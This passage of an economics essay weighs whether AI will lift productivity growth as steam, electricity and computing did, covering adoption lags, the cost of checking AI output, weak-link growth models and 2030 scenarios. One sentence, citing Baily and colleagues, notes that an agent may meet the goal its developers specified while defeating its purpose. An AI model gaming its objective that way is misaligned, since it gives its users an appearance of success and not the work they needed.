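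If agents take over that work, they shorten the lag, but only the part of it that consists of software. Suppose a share *f* of the remaining delay is work that agents can do, and they do it *k* times faster. Then

$$\text{new delay}=\left(1-f+\frac{f}{k}\right)\times\text{old delay}$$

If AI follows computing's lag of about 25 years, counted from the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, its boom will come in 2037, 11 years from now. If 40 per cent of the remaining delay is software work and agents do it ten times faster, the 11 years become 7 and the boom arrives in 2033. Even infinitely fast agents would save less than a year more. If the share is 80 per cent and agents are ten times faster, the delay falls to about 3 years. Nobody has measured this share, so these figures are not forecasts. Once agents are fast, their speed matters less than how much of the delay comes from training staff,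 changing managers' responsibilities and rewriting contracts and regulations.

Firms also need to reorganise somewhat to use agents. Baily and colleagues warn that firms have to program and test agents for each job, and that an agent may score well on the goal its developers specified while defeating the purpose behind it. An agent with access to a company's systems can also do more harm than a chatbot, so firms have reason to introduce agents gradually.

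### Mental work and the cost of checking it

Steam engines replaced muscle power. Computers took over calculation, record-keeping and the search for information. Generative AI writes, programs and analyses, so it applies to a much larger share of what office workers do. A forecaster might reasonably expect larger gains from it than from computing.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. He argues that computers did their core work predictably. A spreadsheet could spread a mistake that someone had typed into it but did not invent arithmetic, and a search engine could return irrelevant pages but did not make up sources. People could therefore swap the slow method for the fast one without checking the result. AI can be wrong in plausible ways, so someone with the expertise it was supposed to replace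 has to check its work. Frey calls this checking a "verification tax". He cites an emergency court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, that contained invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found.

The argument comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, AI needs *d* minutes to draft it, a person needs *c* minutes to check the draft, and a share *p* of drafts are so poor that the person has to start again. AI saves time on average if

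$$d+c<(1-p)\,T$$

Suppose AI takes five minutes to draft work that would take an expert an hour, and the expert has to redo one draft in five from scratch. If checking each draft takes 20 minutes, the average time falls from 60 minutes to 37. If checking takes 50 minutes, because the expert has to reconstruct the reasoning, the average rises to 67. Even if more reliable AI cut failures to one in twenty, the average with 50-minute checks would still be 58 minutes. Large savings come only when people can check faster or feel safe checking less.

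Field experiments support the general point that the gains from AI depend on the task. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service agents, whose work is standardised and easy to judge, by about 14 per cent on average. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the size of the slowdown is weak evidence about programming today. Frey would need newer evidence to show that the time spent checking AI's work still cancels the gains in programming. Programming also fits his argument less well in one respect, because software can run many of the checks.

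He also relies on weak evidence for the whole economy. He cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked, and which grew only 0.2 per cent over the year to the end of 2025. The official measure of output per hour grew about 2 per cent. One year of either series cannot show whether AI has succeeded or failed.

The checking problem is real, and Frey may be right that earlier digital tools largely avoided it, but factories had it too. When mass production turned out parts faster than inspectors could examine them, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out in the 1920s how to judge a production process from samples. Frey wants something comparable for office work, including records of where claims came from, audit trails and clear standards of care. He notes that a federal judge in Texas already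 makes lawyers certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI.

On that reading, checking is another complementary investment, which would delay the gains without cancelling them. But Frey adds that checking could get harder, because firms that use AI for first drafts may hire and train fewer junior staff, and in ten years they may have too few experts to check the work.

### A new method of invention

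The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in the 1920s that the great invention of the nineteenth century was the method of invention. Zvi Griliches, an economist who studied the spread of hybrid maize, gave a clear case. Hybridisation was not a single better variety of maize but a process that breeders could use again and again to create new ones. Baily and colleagues sort other examples into four groups:

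- tools for observing, such as the telescope (1608) and the DNA sequencer (1973)
- tools for analysing, such as the mainframe and the personal computer
- tools for communicating, such as the printing press and the internet's protocols
- ways of organising research, such as General Electric's corporate laboratory (1900)

Crafts applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution, arguing that its essence was a new method of invention that raised technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth, which was slow to come. The economic historian Joel Mokyr similarly argues that people had always invented things, but the Industrial Revolution made technological progress the main engine of the economy. Crafts thought AI might have a comparable effect by making research more productive. In *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a University of Sussex press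 release on his study, he calls it "highly likely" that people will eventually regard AI as a classic general-purpose technology.

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, so anyone who judged the Industrial Revolution by its first sixty years of growth figures would have underestimated it. If AI is the same kind of change, weak productivity figures in the 2020s are compatible with very large gains later. But the same argument could be made for a technology that never delivered such gains.

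Baily and colleagues count the personal computer, the internet's protocols and machine learning among earlier methods of invention. Researchers had all three by 2004, and productivity growth slowed anyway. These tools may have kept growth from slowing further, but the fact that a technology helps researchers is not enough to predict a boom.

There is little evidence that generative AI already helps people invent other things. Scientists use Claude heavily, but requests for help with scientific discovery made up only 0.9 per cent of the total in early 2025. About 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" when discussing their results, but perhaps mainly because the subject was fashionable. AI patents rose by about half from 2018, but they had reached that level by 2019, before ChatGPT, and patents on AI are not evidence that AI helps people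 invent other things. Baily and colleagues originally cited a study which reported that AI greatly speeded up the discovery of new materials, but dropped it after the author's institution questioned whether it was genuine.

Research agents are the more important development, since they could do research instead of assisting with it. In 2024 the company Sakana reported that its system, The AI Scientist, could produce a publishable paper for as little as $15. Independent researchers who tested it found that five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Some economists and computer scientists also doubted that language models learn underlying laws at all. In one experiment, a model trained only on records of the board game Othello learned to play sensibly in positions that were not in its training data. Its developers concluded that it had formed an internal representation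 of the game, while critics replied that it had learned many rules of thumb.

Such doubts are weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. But mathematics is the easiest case for AI, because a computer can check a proof. A new drug still has to be tested on patients, and a new economic policy has to be tried in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies will not, and should not, let AI run such experiments at great speed. The checking problem that Frey describes in offices therefore also arises in laboratories, and it affects some sciences more than others.

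### The case that AI will spread like a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that its effects will arrive gradually, through people and institutions, even if the technology itself advances very quickly. They still compare it with electricity and expect it to transform most work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and expects the full effects to take decades.

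| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much people gain | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps | Surveys of use | People need time to learn, and mistakes may be dangerous |
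| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Each stage has its own limit, so a breakthrough at the first does not remove the delay at the last. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but developing driverless cars took more than two decades because they had to improve on real roads, where safety restricted how fast developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because officials can understand them.

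They add that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already produced the easy gains. In law and scientific research, rivals may also use their extra output against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off.

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that they studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors can open ChatGPT themselves, whereas hospitals buy prediction software through committees. The group cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Because AI can take instructions in ordinary language, it fits into a job much as a human assistant would.

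Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12 per cent of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Many of the other uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. Two surveys of "use" can evidently differ sixfold. Growth in output per hour depends on how much work changes across the whole economy. The bold minority therefore matters less to that growth than the AI Futures Project suggests, unless it takes business from everybody else.

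The group has a stronger case about the AI companies themselves, which face few of the usual delays because they are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and use new models immediately. In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to help remove the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of those obstacles lie outside AI systems, so better design can't overcome them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

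Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this would not make AI a normal technology in the same class as electricity. This is a fair objection to the reference class, because the light bulb and the dynamo in the made-up example above also looked the same for five years.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey whose median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. This 69-year gap is close to the lag for Watt's steam engine. But the gap was 104 years in the survey taken a year earlier, and changing the wording of a question can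 move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the figure reflects the respondents' uncertainty more than anything about AI.

When Narayanan and Kapoor were asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they say, the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. Their forecast that AI's effects will take decades can still be tested. It would be hard to defend if, by 2035, AI had begun adding more to annual productivity growth than computing did at its peak.

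## Could AI raise growth far more than steam or electricity did?

In principle it could. If machines did nearly all work, including research, standard growth theory would allow output to grow by 10 per cent a year or much more, compared with the roughly 2 per cent Americans are used to. No earlier general-purpose technology brought growth close to that rate. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which past events are comparable to AI, and about how much the work AI cannot do would hold back the rest of the economy.

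### Electricity or the Industrial Revolution?

Economists who class AI with steam, electricity and computing mostly expect it to add about one percentage point a year to growth, or less. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) has collected many of these forecasts, along with those of people who work in AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that almost all the economists in the collection expect an effect below 3 per cent a year, while the people who work in AI expect as much as 30 per cent.

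The insiders' figures make more sense if AI is compared with the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. That comparison might fit if AI could replace most human labour. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, separates these two revolutions from the many general-purpose technologies and thinks AI may turn out to belong with them.

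Robin Hanson had quantified the idea in 2000. He described two million years of world output as a sequence of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. He suggested, cautiously, that another mode might appear within a century and double the economy in days. Hanson now expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, so he has drawn opposite forecasts from past growth modes and past technologies.

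The usual definition of "explosive" growth, 30 per cent a year for the whole world, comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out.

Supporters of this view argue that AI could restore a feedback loop that operated for most of history. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which improved technology again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI could restore it because firms can spend extra output on building more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give this as one of three main reasons why growth could speed up about tenfold. The others are that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating much of the economy in a short time would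 bring a burst of extra output. They reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

Tamay Besiroglu also argued from history in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He said world output once took centuries to double and has recently taken 20 to 25 years, so a large acceleration would have a precedent. Clancy preferred to compare AI with electricity, chemicals and computers. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that includes all three technologies.

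The historical case depends on whether one measures an acceleration as a ratio or a difference. Suppose growth was 0.1 per cent a year before industrialisation and 2 per cent afterwards. Another twentyfold increase would bring it to 40 per cent, while another increase of 1.9 points would bring it to about 4 per cent. If the early figure was 0.05 per cent instead, repeating the ratio would give 80 per cent, but repeating the difference would still give about 4. Nobody can measure growth before 1700 to within 0.05 points, so the ratio is a very unreliable guide.

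The Industrial Revolution also took decades to speed up growth, so someone could accept the comparison with AI and still expect ordinary growth in the 2030s. Besiroglu's other precedent is the faster growth of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. They have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year, which shows that an economy can build factories and housing at that speed. But those countries were adopting existing technology, and AI would also have to supply new technology.

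Confident forecasts of acceleration have also failed before. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist in the late 1960s who saw more people going to university and computers helping to design better computers. That economist could sensibly have predicted that growth was about to double, but American growth slumped after 1970.

### How automated research could speed up growth

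Growth economists often describe research with an equation of this kind:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A}=\frac{\nu R}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, *ν* is a constant, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. A common estimate of *β* for the whole American economy is 3.1, which means research effort has to grow 3.1 per cent a year to keep technology improving by 1 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly reports that research effort has to double every 13 years just to hold growth steady.

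Suppose technology is improving by 1 per cent a year when AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, after which that effort grows at its old rate. Solving the equation gives the following path.

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology | Level compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% a year | the same |
| 10 | 2.9% | 48% higher |
| 20 | 1.9% | 70% higher |
| 40 | 1.4% | 91% higher |
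| Long run | 1% | 110% higher |

Annual growth would be almost 4 percentage points higher for the first ten years, comfortably more than the electricity boom added. But the gain would then fade, because researchers would use up the easier ideas faster. For growth to keep accelerating, better technology has to increase research effort. If each 1 per cent improvement in technology increased research effort by more than 3.1 per cent, for example because firms used it to build more and better AI researchers, the growth rate would rise without limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, works out the conditions for this and shows how bottlenecks could prevent it even if machines did almost every task.

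Research has bottlenecks of its own, since somebody has to run the trials and build the instruments. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors that if AI did all the nonphysical work in each field, output would rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only double in some other sciences. Physical work takes up a large part of the effort in the fields where output only doubles, and many of the discoveries that raise output per hour come from such fields.

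Automating production could also raise growth, even without new ideas. Today, a worker's second computer adds much less output than the first. If machines could do every task, including making more machines, each extra machine would add as much as the last. Suppose machines worth 100 produce output worth 30 a year, their owners reinvest half of it, and machines worth 5 wear out each year. The stock of machines, and therefore output, then grows by 10 per cent a year indefinitely. This works only if machines can do everything, and the argument about weak links concerns the case where they can't.

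### Weak links

A weak link is a task that limits the whole because nothing else can replace it. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones applying the idea to computers. He says a modern desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

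Suppose that half of all spending goes on tasks that AI takes over and makes nearly free, while nothing can substitute for the other half. If the people who did the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, twice as many people do those, and output doubles. It can't rise further, however good AI becomes at its half. If the displaced workers can't find work in the other half, output rises by less.

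The ceiling is higher if buyers can switch towards whatever has become cheap. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is 0 when no switching is possible. For any *σ* below 1, if AI makes a share *s* of spending free,

$$\text{output can rise at most by a factor of}\;\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of spending that becomes free | No substitution (*σ* = 0) | Some substitution (*σ* = 0.5) |
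|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

If *σ* is 1 or more, there is no limit. The table explains much of the disagreement. Someone who expects AI to take over a third of tasks sees a limit of about double, while someone who expects it to take over nine-tenths sees almost no limit.

Weak links limit how high output can go, but not how fast it gets there. Doubling output over 40 years adds about 1.7 points a year to growth, roughly what computing added at its peak. Doubling it over ten years adds about 7 points a year, which no earlier technology has done. The weak-links argument therefore leads to a modest growth forecast only if one also assumes that automation is slow.

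In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti took the speed of automation from the historical record. They found that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did, and that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their model, AI automates both production and research and growth accelerates for 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. That implies about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year between those dates, less than information technology contributed in the late 1990s.

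Other assumptions lead to different answers. Asterisk reports that in some of Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, growth passes 20 per cent and heads towards infinity. In a model by the research group Epoch AI (*AI and explosive growth redux*), growth may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, although explosive growth of 30 per cent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 per cent. By the formula above, with some substitution, automating 30 per cent of tasks can roughly double output. Growth of 20 per cent could therefore last about four years, unless AI took over more tasks or firms put much more capital into the remaining tasks.

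Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Jones and Tonetti's evidence comes from decades in which people remained better than machines at a large share of tasks, so it is a good guide to technologies that automate tasks a few at a time, as earlier ones did. It can't show what would happen if one technology learned most of the remaining tasks within a few years, because that has never happened.

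### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the most detailed attempt so far to connect these assumptions to growth figures. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an American economy that would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. AI can help with or take over only "cognitive" work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 per cent of workers. To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is

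*TFP gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving each time*

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent by the start of 2030. Acemoglu's much lower forecast uses the same kind of multiplication with smaller inputs.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
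| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every four automated | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

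AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in the modest scenario, almost exactly what steam added to British labour productivity growth at its peak. It adds 3.4 points in the substantial scenario, nearly twice what computing added in its best years, and 13.4 in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 per cent expected AI to save no time on a task that suited it.

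The growth figures follow fairly directly from the assumptions about how fast AI spreads. All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI doing or assisting about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work. That share must triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario, and rise more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one. Bick, Blandin and Deming find that the share of working hours assisted by generative AI has been growing by nearly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, 1.4 per cent would become about 3.4 per cent by 2030, slightly below the modest scenario. The two measures define AI use differently, but their growth rates can still be compared. Only a sharp acceleration, which rapidly improving AI agents could cause, would produce the other two scenarios.

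Automated research, the main reason many people expect explosive growth, plays almost no part in these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as it raises GDP. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. They acknowledge that this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research improves AI itself. The model also leaves out robots, so it is of little use for forecasting growth after 2030.

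### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026) answer "probably not" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, an essay that appeared alongside the scenarios. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that textbook growth theory permits double-digit growth. But they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast.

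They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before its growth rate. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles output in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 per cent multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. Most people who would readily predict 15 per cent growth would hesitate to predict that their country will be a hundred times richer by the 2050s.

In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

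- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to personal services or to goods that need scarce land and materials.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself improve explosively.

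The case is persuasive on the first two conditions, which are the same problems of slow adoption and weak links. The third is also serious. In the extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are only 0.5 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81 per cent higher. Output would therefore depend heavily on capital owners spending or investing their gains, and the model doesn't allow for a slump in demand.

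The fifth condition looks unnecessary, at least for a short burst of growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent with hardly any help from automated research, because AI takes over so much office work so quickly. Explosive research would matter more for keeping growth that high after the easily automated work ran out.

Moll and Imas are the sceptics in this exchange, so their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is also a sign of how far the argument has moved. It implies that AI would add 2 to 3 points a year for more than a decade, which is more than computing added even in its best few years. That would make AI more powerful than any technology in the usual list, and a comparison with electricity or computing alone would not produce such a high number.

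Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, with him and Andrew Ho betting against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, at any time up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises within a year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. They stake $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a probability of one in five. A rebound from a recession won't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. The extreme scenario would settle the bet in 2030, but MacAskill's side would lose if growth were 10 per cent a year until 2033, about five times the historical rate. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) lists Hanson among those betting against.

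### What would favour each side before 2030

Forecasters and AI experts disagree about how likely very fast growth is, and exchanging arguments has not brought them closer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent among the forecasters and 25 per cent among the experts. After the groups had read each other's reasoning, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the experts' stayed at 25. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve.

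Moll and Imas also expect AI to gain new abilities, so such gains are poor evidence for deciding between the two sides. Figures on use, productivity and jobs are better evidence. The first three rows of the table apply the growth curves that Korinek and colleagues specify. The second row is based on the assumption that the share of working hours assisted by AI, which was 6.3 per cent in mid-2026, grows in proportion to the share of work done with AI.

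| Indicator | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI, start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Working hours assisted by AI, start of 2028 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| Extra TFP growth, mid-2026 to start of 2028 | 0.1 points a year | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers, 2030 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income, 2030 (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

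Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI improves and spreads. He is right about how widely AI is used, but productivity statistics will take longer to distinguish the scenarios. Revisions often change official figures by several tenths of a percentage point, so only the extreme scenario would stand out by the start of 2028. A forecaster who expects explosive growth by 2030 should therefore expect AI to assist about a third of working hours by early 2028, and should become much less confident if the figure is nearer 10 per cent.

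GDP growth is a poor early signal, because building data centres raises it even if AI makes nobody more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the building boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent so far, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings his estimate to about 0.6 per cent. He sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that the American economy would grow by more than 3.3 per cent in 2027 (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year*, 2026). Growth of 3.3 per cent would still be slower than the 4.7 per cent of 1999, so it would not show that AI raises growth more than computing did.

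Prices and spending could show whether weak links are holding growth back. If AI made legal drafting and programming very cheap, but people spent the savings on nursing, housing and repairs that AI had not made cheaper, AI's gains would count for less and less in overall growth. That would support Jones and Tonetti's view. A rapid fall in the cost of physical work, such as construction or laboratory testing, would be evidence for the other side, because it would mean that machines were taking over the tasks that had been the weak links.
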